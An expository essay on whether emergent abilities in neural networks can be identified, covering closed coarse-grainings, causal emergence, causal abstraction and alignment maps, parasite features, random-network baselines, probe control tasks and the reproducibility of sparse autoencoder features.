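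Another success is much less informative. The automaton known as rule 110 can carry out any computation, so no general method can predict everything it will do. But one pattern of five cells can appear only in the starting state. Israeli and Goldenfeld could therefore colour a summary cell black if its block shows this pattern and white otherwise. The resulting simpler rule, that every summary cell turns white and stays white, is exactly right but gives almost no information about rule 110.

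The number of candidates in such a search grows quickly with block size. With two summary colours, there are 14 ways to summarise a block of two cells and 65,534 ways to summarise a block of four, not counting those that give every block the same colour. For blocks of two cells, the number of candidates does not explain Israeli and Goldenfeld's success. They could coarse-grain about a third of the 256 rules, but the same search on random rules of the same size succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. The automata evidently have a structure that random rules lack. Research on language models uses randomly initialised networks for the same kind of comparison.

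For large blocks, however, an automaton almost certainly has a closed coarse-graining. Most automata have some pattern that cannot arise while they run, so the trick used on rule 110 works for nearly all of them once the blocks are big enough. Israeli and Goldenfeld repeated part of the experiment with summaries that had to colour exactly half of the block states black, and success was still nearly certain for rules with short enough descriptions. Their evidence is numerical, and they had no proof of the general claim. If they are right, we learn very little from being told that an automaton has a closed coarse-graining at some scale, because nearly all automata do. Specifying the summary states and the block size would be more informative.

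The 16 failures are no easier to interpret, because Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had only lacked the computing power to try larger blocks. But if someone names a particular grouping, two states in the same group with different transition probabilities are enough to refute it.

### Rules for choosing

Closure alone does not select a coarse-graining, so researchers have proposed further rules. Shalizi and Moore ask for the coarsest grouping that still allows the best possible predictions. They start from the quantities an observer can measure and put two histories of measurements into the same group, called a causal state, if both lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows. A causal state carries all the information in the past that helps to predict future measurements. Any other grouping that predicts equally well only subdivides the causal states, up to cases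 of probability zero, so the coarsest one is unique. The collapse into one state fails this test whenever the past helps to predict the future, because it discards the information needed for the prediction.

Shalizi and Moore compare levels of description by their predictive efficiency, which is the information a state gives about the future divided by the information needed to specify the state. They estimate it for a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature. Specifying the gas's internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict the energy a millisecond later, so the efficiency is 0.87. Specifying every molecule takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, of which half help to predict the molecules' states a nanosecond later, so the efficiency is 0.5. Shalizi and Moore say that one set of variables emerges from another if it is a coarse-graining of the other and has a higher efficiency.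 A claim of emergence can fail under this rule because some coarse-grainings lower the efficiency, which their colleague James Crutchfield has called "submergence".

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, require the same agreement between two routes as Liu and Zhang, but also require the map to stay fixed over time. Otherwise emergence would be trivial, because one could keep adjusting the map until it fitted. For example, someone who may decide after each coin toss which side to call "heads" can truthfully report that heads and tails alternate. Carroll and Parola also distinguish maps with a short description, such as an average over molecules, from maps that amount to a long list of special cases. They count both as emergence, but the distinction suggests that researchers could require any rule for reading variables out of a network to be short compared with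 the behaviour it is meant to explain.

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed choosing the grouping with the most effective information. If an experimenter sets a system to each of its states equally often, effective information is the average number of bits that the next state carries about the state the experimenter set. Grouping can increase effective information by removing noise, and Hoel and his colleagues call it causal emergence when the grouped system has more than the detailed one. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* that a user of the theory must either fix a grouping beforehand or search for the one that maximises effective information.

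Critics object that the search does not constrain which groupings are admissible. Liu and Zhang note that the original method does not penalise a grouping for failing to be closed. For example, suppose a machine has two interchangeable normal states, an overheated state and a broken state. From a normal state, it moves to each normal state with probability 0.4 and overheats with probability 0.2. From the overheated state, it returns to each normal state with probability 0.4 and breaks with probability 0.2. Once broken, it stays broken. The detailed description has 0.75 bits of effective information. Merging only the two normal states gives a closed grouping and raises the figure to 0.79 bits. The maximum, 0.82 bits, comes from merging the overheated state with the normal ones as well, which leaves only "working" and "broken". This grouping is not closed, and it hides whether the machine has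 overheated, even though the machine can break only from the overheated state.

The same grouping illustrates a second objection, that grouping states and grouping time steps need not commute, so their order can change the result. Averaged over its three working states, the machine has a probability of 0.933 of still working after one step. Using this figure twice gives 0.871 for two steps, but following the detailed states for two steps before averaging gives 0.907. The summary description therefore has no single correct account of two steps. With a closed grouping, the two calculations always agree.

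According to Liu and Zhang, later versions of the theory tighten the rule by requiring that the summary states also predict the detailed states to a prescribed accuracy. Yuan and colleagues describe an alternative by Fernando Rosas and colleagues, who define emergence through information that several variables carry only jointly. This definition doesn't require a coarse-graining, but anyone who applies the Rosas group's numerical method to data must still choose a summary variable first. The method also provides only a sufficient condition for emergence, so a negative result is inconclusive.

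Reasonable rules can give opposite results for the same closed grouping. In the four-state chain, merging state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4 raises the predictive efficiency from 0.16 to 0.19, so the groups emerge by Shalizi and Moore's definition. The same merger lowers the effective information from 0.31 to 0.19 bits, so there is no causal emergence by Hoel's definition. These results don't contradict each other, because the two quantities measure different things. But a researcher who computes both and reports only the favourable one is also choosing after seeing the results.

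Liu and Zhang give a geometrical example of the same freedom. They replaced an irregular polygon with 81 corners by one with nine, averaging each run of nine neighbouring corners. The polygon's distance from perfect symmetry fell from 0.531 to 0.042 by one measure but rose from 7.163 to 7.843 by another. They had required both to improve, so they did not count this as emergence, but they acknowledge that using only the first measure would have reversed the verdict. Liu and Zhang want to keep the concept of emergence, but they share the concern about redescription. They warn that, without an independent reason for the chosen property and the permitted groupings, a claim of emergence may merely restate that a preferred description does better on a preferred measure.

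### Does emergence depend on the observer?

If several coarse-grainings are defensible, perhaps emergence depends on perspective. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, writes that what people call emergent typically depends on the limits of their knowledge and tools. Few people would call the brown made by mixing red and green paint emergent, but a physicist who tried to trace the mixture down to quantum mechanics would not find the result trivial. Brodu, in *A Synthesis and a Practical Approach to Complex Systems*, finds the idea of levels circular, because people introduce higher and lower levels to ask whether one emerges from the other, and then identify the higher level by what emerges there.

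Shalizi and Moore accept part of this. The observer decides what to measure and what to predict, and someone interested in the total energy of a gas needs different variables from someone interested in its local currents. In their words, "Nature has no preferred questions." But once the observer has chosen, the dynamics of the system determine the causal states. Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain many of their automata in more than one way. They reach a similar view, that the system determines which coarse-grainings are valid and the observer chooses among them.

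Usefulness to an observer can also rest on something objective. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing it item by item, whether or not anybody has found that description. For example, describing a traffic jam is shorter than listing the cars, even if nobody is interested in traffic. Carroll and Parola apply this idea to emergence. Throwing away most of the information about a system usually ruins predictions, so it is a substantial fact about the system when good predictions are still possible.

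Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, makes this idea precise. Israeli and Goldenfeld apply it to their blocks. For blocks of four black or white cells, a complete table of a block's next state, given its current state and those of its two neighbours, has 4,096 entries of four bits each, or 16,384 bits. A program could generate the table from the original eight-bit rule and an instruction to run it four times. Changing the programming language alters such lengths by at most a fixed amount, regardless of the observer. However, no general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so although a short description proves that an object is compressible, failing to find one does not prove that it is incompressible.

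Carroll and Parola do not discuss when such patterns exist or how to quantify them, so the reply from compressibility does not by itself supply a test for language models. But it does weaken the inference that an observer who chose the question must also have invented the answer. In the four-state chain, for example, whether the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} are closed does not depend on whether anyone finds them interesting.

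### Searching among many candidates

So far the transition probabilities have been known exactly. Researchers who study a trained network have to estimate such quantities from samples, so a search can also succeed by luck. Suppose a researcher has 100 candidate summaries of a network's activity, none of which has anything to do with the ability under study. The researcher tests each at the 5 per cent level, so each has a one in 20 chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one candidate passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. A paper that reported only a passing candidate would seem to present good evidence for it.

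A hundred candidates is a small search, since even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. If all of those groupings were useless, about 5,800 would still be expected to pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Groupings that differ in the placement of one state tend to pass or fail together, so the chance of at least one false success rises more slowly than it would if the tests were independent, but the expected number of false successes is the same.

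A grouping passes a test for closure if the researcher finds no difference between the states in a group, so it can also pass because there is too little data to detect one. Suppose a researcher observes ten transitions from state 1 of the four-state chain and ten from state 3. The true probabilities of staying in the group {1, 3} are 0.7 from state 1 and 0.4 from state 3, but with so few observations a standard test will usually miss the difference. With 100 observations of each state, it will almost always find it. A claim of closure therefore needs a stated tolerance and enough data to show that the mismatch is within it.

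A researcher can correct for selection in several ways. One is to name a single candidate before looking at the test data, so that a useless candidate has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. If all 100 must be tried, the researcher can require each to pass at the 0.05 per cent level, which keeps the chance of any false success below 5 per cent. Or the researcher can search freely in one part of the data and test the winner once on a part held out from the search. This last method lets people find a structure in the usual way, by looking for whatever produces the behaviour, without counting the search itself as evidence. But it works only if the held-out data stay out of the search. A researcher who goes back to them with the next-best candidate after each failure, and is prepared to test 20 useless candidates, has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one pass.

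These precautions guard against summaries that pass by luck, but some summaries pass on any data, however early the researcher announces them. The collapse into a single state is one example, and the summary of rule 110 that is always white after the start is another. To exclude them, the researcher has to specify in advance how much the summary must predict, as well as how accurately.

Held-out data can also contain the same coincidence as the data used in the search. In Lee and colleagues' translation example, no number of held-out sentences from the same training text could distinguish the profession reading from the gender reading. Success on new data also does not show that the network uses the variable or that smaller models lack it, and the internal-structure definition requires both.

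Researchers often fix a search procedure in advance rather than a particular grouping. The procedure uses data to learn an alignment map, which translates activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Fixing the procedure rules something out only if the procedure could fail, and it can't fail if the map is flexible enough to fit any algorithm to any network.

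## Whether any algorithm can be read into any network

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if nothing restricts how we map physical states to computational ones, almost any object runs almost any program. For example, a traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock warming in the sun gets slightly warmer every minute, so it never repeats a state. We can label its states in minutes 1, 4 and 7 "red", those in minutes 2, 5 and 8 "green", and those in minutes 3, 6 and 9 "amber". Under this mapping, the rock goes through the traffic light's states in the right order, so it seems to run the traffic light's program.

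The translation fits what the rock did, but it implies nothing about what the rock would have done in other circumstances. If the traffic light has a button that turns it red early, nothing about the rock corresponds to pressing the button. David Chalmers made a similar reply to the triviality arguments. He described a program's state as a combination of several components, and required a physical system implementing the program to have a separate part for each. The causal relations among the parts must also match those among the components, including for transitions that never occurred. Many philosophers assumed that such a requirement would rule out trivial translations.

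### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

Causal abstraction turns Chalmers's requirement into mathematics. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. They treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value. Write τ for the translation of network states into algorithm states, and ω for the translation of interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

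τ(outcome of the network under intervention i) = outcome of the algorithm under intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. As with closed coarse-grainings, two routes must lead to the same result, but here they must do so even after somebody has tampered with the system.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It receives two pairs of binary digits and decides whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the digits match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, B₁ and B₂, which record whether the digits match in the first and second pairs, and it answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

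The network's first hidden layer has four units. Two of them hold x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative values replaced by zero, so both are zero if the first pair matches and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. The other two units do the same for the second pair. If a is the sum of the first two units and b the sum of the other two, the rest of the network computes

output = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

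An output of zero means yes, and anything above zero means no. The translation sets B₁ to "match" if the first two units are equal, and B₂ to "match" if the other two are equal.

A researcher can test this translation with an interchange intervention, which is patching aimed at a variable of a proposed algorithm. Here, the researcher runs the network on the input (1, 1, 1, 0) but sets the first pair's units to the values they have when the input is (1, 0, 0, 0).

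| Run | First pair's units | Second pair's units | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Input (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Input (1, 1, 1, 0) with the first pair's units from (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

Both ordinary runs output "no", but the mixture outputs "yes". The algorithm predicts this because neither pair matches when B₁ comes from the other input. The result is impressive because copying either run's answer would have given "no".

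Trained networks, however, usually spread information about a variable over many neurons. In a network that had learned this task by itself, researchers could not match B₁ and B₂ to groups of neurons, but they could match them to new coordinates after rotating the layer's activity. An alignment map therefore now begins with a reversible change of coordinates, then assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable. The researcher converts the activity to these coordinates, swaps the values for one variable, converts back, and runs the rest of the network. A method called distributed alignment search trains the map so that the network's answers after such swaps agree with the algorithm's. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test swaps on which they agree.

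### The theorem

Nothing in the definition limits how complicated the change of coordinates may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
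- No two inputs produce the same activity at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input. This is almost certain for language models with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm one of its own and still leave one spare in every layer.
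- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values arising from real inputs, which are the ones researchers test in practice.

Two-digit addition shows how the proof works. Suppose a researcher wants to find a variable for carrying a one in a network that adds correctly. The network's activity on 27 + 64 differs from its activity on every other sum, so a flexible enough map can encode "carry" in one coordinate and everything else in the others. If the researcher then swaps in "no carry" from 18 + 11, the algorithm predicts 81 instead of 91. No real sum produces this mixture of coordinates, so the map can translate it back into any unused pattern of activity, including one from which the rest of the network outputs 81. There are always enough unused patterns, because the inputs are countable and the patterns form a continuum. The map is in effect a lookup table with an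 entry for every swap, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

"Any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network, so the theorem does not show that an adding network can be read as a chess program. The theorem still supports the sceptic's objection, because if the map is unrestricted and the five assumptions hold, even a network that stores all 810,000 three-digit sums separately counts as having a variable for carrying.

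### What trained maps can find

An alignment that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. Identity maps only select which neurons stand for each variable. Linear maps rotate the activity first. Non-linear maps first pass it through a small reversible neural network.

Their first task was a version of the pairs problem, which a three-layer network solved with over 99% accuracy. Identity maps generally did worst. The accuracy of linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network compares each pair early and then no longer keeps the results in an accessible form. With non-linear maps this pattern vanished, and accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map even reached over 80% on a network with random weights. But all three kinds of map scored about 50%, roughly chance, on an algorithm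 that copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, since the layer does seem to contain the first item.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Those with 31 million and 70 million did not, but non-linear maps could also align the algorithm with them, although less accurately after training. With random weights, the alignment was 100% accurate for models of every size.

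The theorem does not cover networks that fail the task, so this evidence is purely experimental. An alignment map is reversible, so translating a network's activity and translating it back without a swap changes nothing, and a network that answered wrongly still does. If it answers correctly after a swap, the map must have supplied much of the missing computation.

### How many explanations fit a small network

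Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a related problem without training any maps, so the power of the trained maps may not fully explain these results. They used networks small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

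They first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute the function correctly when the rest is removed. For each circuit, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that was consistent with the neurons' activity. There were 45,543 of these interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that behaved like its variables under interchange interventions. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

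Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds because they did not search the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

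These counts show that many explanations fit, which is a weaker result than the theorem's. Some networks had no valid explanation of the kind the search allowed, so the criteria could reject a candidate. Many of the 159 alignments place the same algorithm in different neurons. "Exclusive or" has only four inputs, apart from added noise, which leaves little evidence for choosing between explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on up to four functions at once, the number of explanations fell. For emergence, the counts mean that two researchers can agree that a network formed intermediate variables but have no way to settle which ones.

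### Parasite features

The theorem about arbitrary maps does not apply to linear maps, which most researchers use. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. For example, a model might write "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones, with an internal setting for the verb, n, that is negative for "is" and positive for "are". We could add a neuron g that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones but has no outgoing connections, so it would not affect anything. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so n could be −0.5 for each.

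An alignment map may use the sum g + n and the difference g − n as coordinates. For "the man" these are −1.5 and −0.5, and for "the woman" they are 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "the man" but replaces the sum with the one from "the woman". A sum of 0.5 and a difference of −0.5 give g = 0 and n = 0.5, so the model writes "the man are". This makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, which it never does. The effect appears because the sum mixes g, which differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect the verb, with n, which does affect the verb but is the same for both inputs.

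Real models have many directions that distinguish inputs, so this doesn't require an artificial neuron. Sutter and colleagues found the false connection between gender and verb number in a billion-parameter Pythia model, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. They also prove that linear maps can always make such a connection if the two directions separate the activity clearly enough, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

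The gender example does no harm by itself, because nobody would have proposed that gender determines verb number. The addition example is more troubling, because a public benchmark had suggested that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model adds two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether to carry a one. Researchers could not find this variable with rotations. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found coordinates they could use to change the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. But when they removed those coordinates, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. Since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits produce a carry, removing a variable that the model relied on should have spoiled far more sums. This is strong evidence that the model does not rely on those coordinates to carry,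 but it is not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

### Why prefer linear maps?

The most common reply to all these results is to allow only simple maps. One reason to choose linear maps is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activity it receives, so later layers can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. Geiger and colleagues call linear decodability a decent heuristic for what information the rest of a system can use. They know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that plays a causal role and has a non-linear representation. Linear maps also gave more plausible results than flexible ones in the Pythia experiments. For the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this result suggestive but say they cannot turn it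 into a formal argument. They add that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

Small recurrent networks are a counterexample to linearity as a general rule. When researchers trained some to repeat sequences of symbols, the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. No linear map can separate the resulting layers. A rule that allows only linear maps would miss such variables, and parasite features show that it would also accept some false ones.

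A fallible rule can still make a claim testable if the researcher keeps to it. A researcher who had committed to rotations would have had to report that Llama 3.1 has no carrying variable at the places searched. The same researcher could have reported a success by switching to a more flexible map after the failure, but the removal experiment suggests that report would have been false.

### Predicting new behaviour

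Geiger and colleagues would not restrict the definition. They describe a circuit for the pairs task that computes the whole answer in one step and copies it to the output. A side variable records whether the first pair matches but influences nothing, and no variable records whether the second pair matches. But the answer and the side variable together determine whether the second pair matches, so a suitable translation turns this circuit into the two-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit runs that algorithm in a minimal sense, though they expect many people to deny that it really does. They also say that not every true claim of this kind explains much.

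Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation also predicts what a system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the pictures in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided the child can tell them apart. Geiger and colleagues cite work on language models in which researchers used the location of causal variables to predict performance on altered versions of a task, such as one that gives prices in Turkish lira.

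Requiring a map to generalise rules out some trivial alignments. When Sutter and colleagues trained their map on the Juana and Kristi task with one set of names and tested it with another, accuracy was low. But their maps had done well on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out sample is too easy a test. The parasite features also worked on held-out examples. The false carrying variable was exposed by a prediction that did not involve a swap: if the variable were real, the model should add badly without it. The requirement should therefore also cover consequences that were not used to train the map.

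### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a rule for publication instead. They borrow it from econometrics, where researchers who make causal claims have to state the assumptions that let them infer causation from their data. Researchers who make causal claims about networks would say so in the abstract and name the strategy that supports the claim. They would also list their assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. Lin and Liu list two assumptions for causal abstraction: that the correspondence between network and algorithm survives intervention, and that the search finds real alignments and not artefacts. High interchange accuracy does not test the second assumption, as parasite features illustrate.

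Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a dedicated section on such assumptions. Eight offered a performance score wholly or partly in their place. One person coded the papers, which Lin and Liu chose for their prominence and variety, so the figures do not measure how common the practice is. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but its coders read only abstracts and basic publication details, so they would probably have missed one.

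Disclosing assumptions lets critics challenge them but doesn't make them true. An author can also choose an assumption after the fact, by trying rotations, then linear maps, then non-linear ones, and honestly disclosing the assumption behind whichever succeeded. To attribute emergence to a model, the author would have to state the permitted maps before the search.

### Living with several explanations

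Another response is to stop expecting a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention a comparison with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. They suggest that one could judge explanations of networks by their usefulness for prediction and control. They do not think simplicity alone is enough to choose between explanations, since it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra node.

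This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a model's output. Even the parasite feature for carrying is useful, because it changes the tens digit on demand. But the internal-structure definition requires variables that produce the ability, and controlling an output through some coordinates does not show that the model normally produces it that way. The definition is compatible with several explanations only if they agree on whether a new intermediate variable has formed. If every explanation that passes the tests contains such a variable, the claim that one has formed is safe even though nobody knows which explanation is right. With unrestricted maps, however, the explanations that pass include every algorithm for the task.

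### When did the representation form?

The word "new" in the definition makes the choice of map matter even more. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to master the Juana and Kristi task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map found the algorithm's variable almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. A four-layer map mostly did too, but did worse at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training, and a linear map came close only in the finished model.

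The eight-layer map finds the representation before training begins, so by that measure it did not form during training, whereas the linear map finds it only as the model learns the task. A researcher who can choose the map after seeing these curves can report that the ability is emergent or that it isn't, and can change when the representation appears to have formed. The same is true of any network in which simple maps succeed later than complicated ones. An attribution avoids this objection only if the researcher fixes the kind of map beforehand, applies it unchanged to the earlier checkpoint or smaller model, and gives up the claim if the map finds the variable there too.

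## What would count as finding a representation independently

Fixing a method beforehand stops a researcher from choosing whichever map gives the desired result, but the method may still report structure that isn't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content. Some places passed the statistical test by chance because the analysis had not corrected for the number of places it tested.

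*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from research on neural networks. It calls a result a "dead salmon" if a complete analysis still returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Probes, searches for circuits and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

Researchers can be wrong about a structure in other ways, so "independent identification" has to involve several requirements. The table lists five, with the mistake each can catch. A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights.

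| Requirement | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| The method finds nothing comparable in a random or untrained network | The structure comes from the input, the architecture or the method, not from training |
| A probe does much better on the real labels than on arbitrary ones | The probe has learned the task by itself |
| The structure recurs across training seeds and methods | The structure is an accident of one run or one tool |
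| Changing the structure changes behaviour as predicted | The information is present, but the network does not use it |
| The structure predicts behaviour that played no part in finding it | The interpretation fits only the cases used in the search |

### Comparison with random networks

*The Dead Salmons* gives an example with BERT, a language model from 2018, whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and compared its internal activity with whether each review was positive. Several directions of activity correlated with the reviews' positivity at the usual 5% level. A correction for multiple tests would remove these weak correlations, as it would have for the salmon.

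It would not remove every such result, because a random network still passes on information about its input. The word "awful" produces different activity from the word "superb" whatever the weights are, and a probe can learn the difference. The paper therefore proposes running the whole analysis on the trained network and on B copies with random weights. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

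p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 copies it can fall to 0.0099.

The test changed the conclusions drawn from some familiar kinds of finding. Linear probes predicted a review's sentiment from every layer of the trained BERT much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the copies. The third experiment tested whether a probe on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model looks up for each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers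 did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, because failing means only that training added nothing measurable to what was already there. This is the relevant comparison for a claim of emergence, since structure that a random network already has is not new. To show that a structure arrived with a particular ability, researchers also need a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint that lacks the ability. *The Dead Salmons* includes partly trained checkpoints and networks in which only one block of layers is random among its possible baselines, and recommends that researchers report which they used.

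The paper places these tests within a statistical account of explanation, which treats an explanation as a simplified substitute for the network. The substitute should give the same answers as the network to a stated set of questions, such as what the network would output if someone changed a certain neuron. The researcher declares the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, then looks for the explanation with the lowest average error. If several explanations tie, the data do not identify a single one, and the researcher should report all of them. Like Lin and Liu's rule for publication, this scheme makes the researcher's choices visible but does not prevent the researcher from making convenient ones.

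### Comparison with arbitrary labels

A probe can also succeed on a trained network for the wrong reason. If the network's activity reveals which word it is reading, a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "under" a preposition, even if the network doesn't represent either category. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For their control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and trained the same probe to predict them. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

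| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good on the real tags, but the large one's success is little evidence about ELMo, because it does almost as well on nonsense tags. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). It may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is which.

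*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that got 74.48% of the random tags right. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper concludes that a representation may contain the information needed to predict labels even when the labels are random. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activity, so a probe scores worse if it needs a lot of data or a complicated rule.

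A control can also be designed to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. The experimenters therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on those. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Position therefore can't fully explain the real probes' performance, but they may still use other shortcuts that this control doesn't test for.

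### Sparse autoencoders and recurrence

Probes need labels, but sparse autoencoders do not. They approximate a network's activity x as a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction, called a feature, and each z is the strength with which it is active. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. In one typical set-up the dictionary has 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 are active at a time. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and describe what they have in common. Since nobody tells the autoencoder what to look for, its features might seem to be the independent evidence that the internal-structure definition needs.

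Many sparse autoencoder features do not recur when training is repeated with a different random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed, counting a feature as shared if two measures matched it to the same close counterpart. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. The figure was 42% in a small Pythia model, and across nine autoencoders trained on that model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so a feature can make sense to a reader and still be an accident of one run. The result depends on the type of autoencoder. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found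 that more than 90% of features recurred, using smaller dictionaries and an older training method that Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable.

More recent work suggests that some of the instability is harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable features contribute little individually, but they often come from a space of a few dimensions that does recur, much as two surveyors can draw different axes on the same flat field. A claim about a single feature can therefore fail the recurrence test even when a claim about the space it lies in passes.

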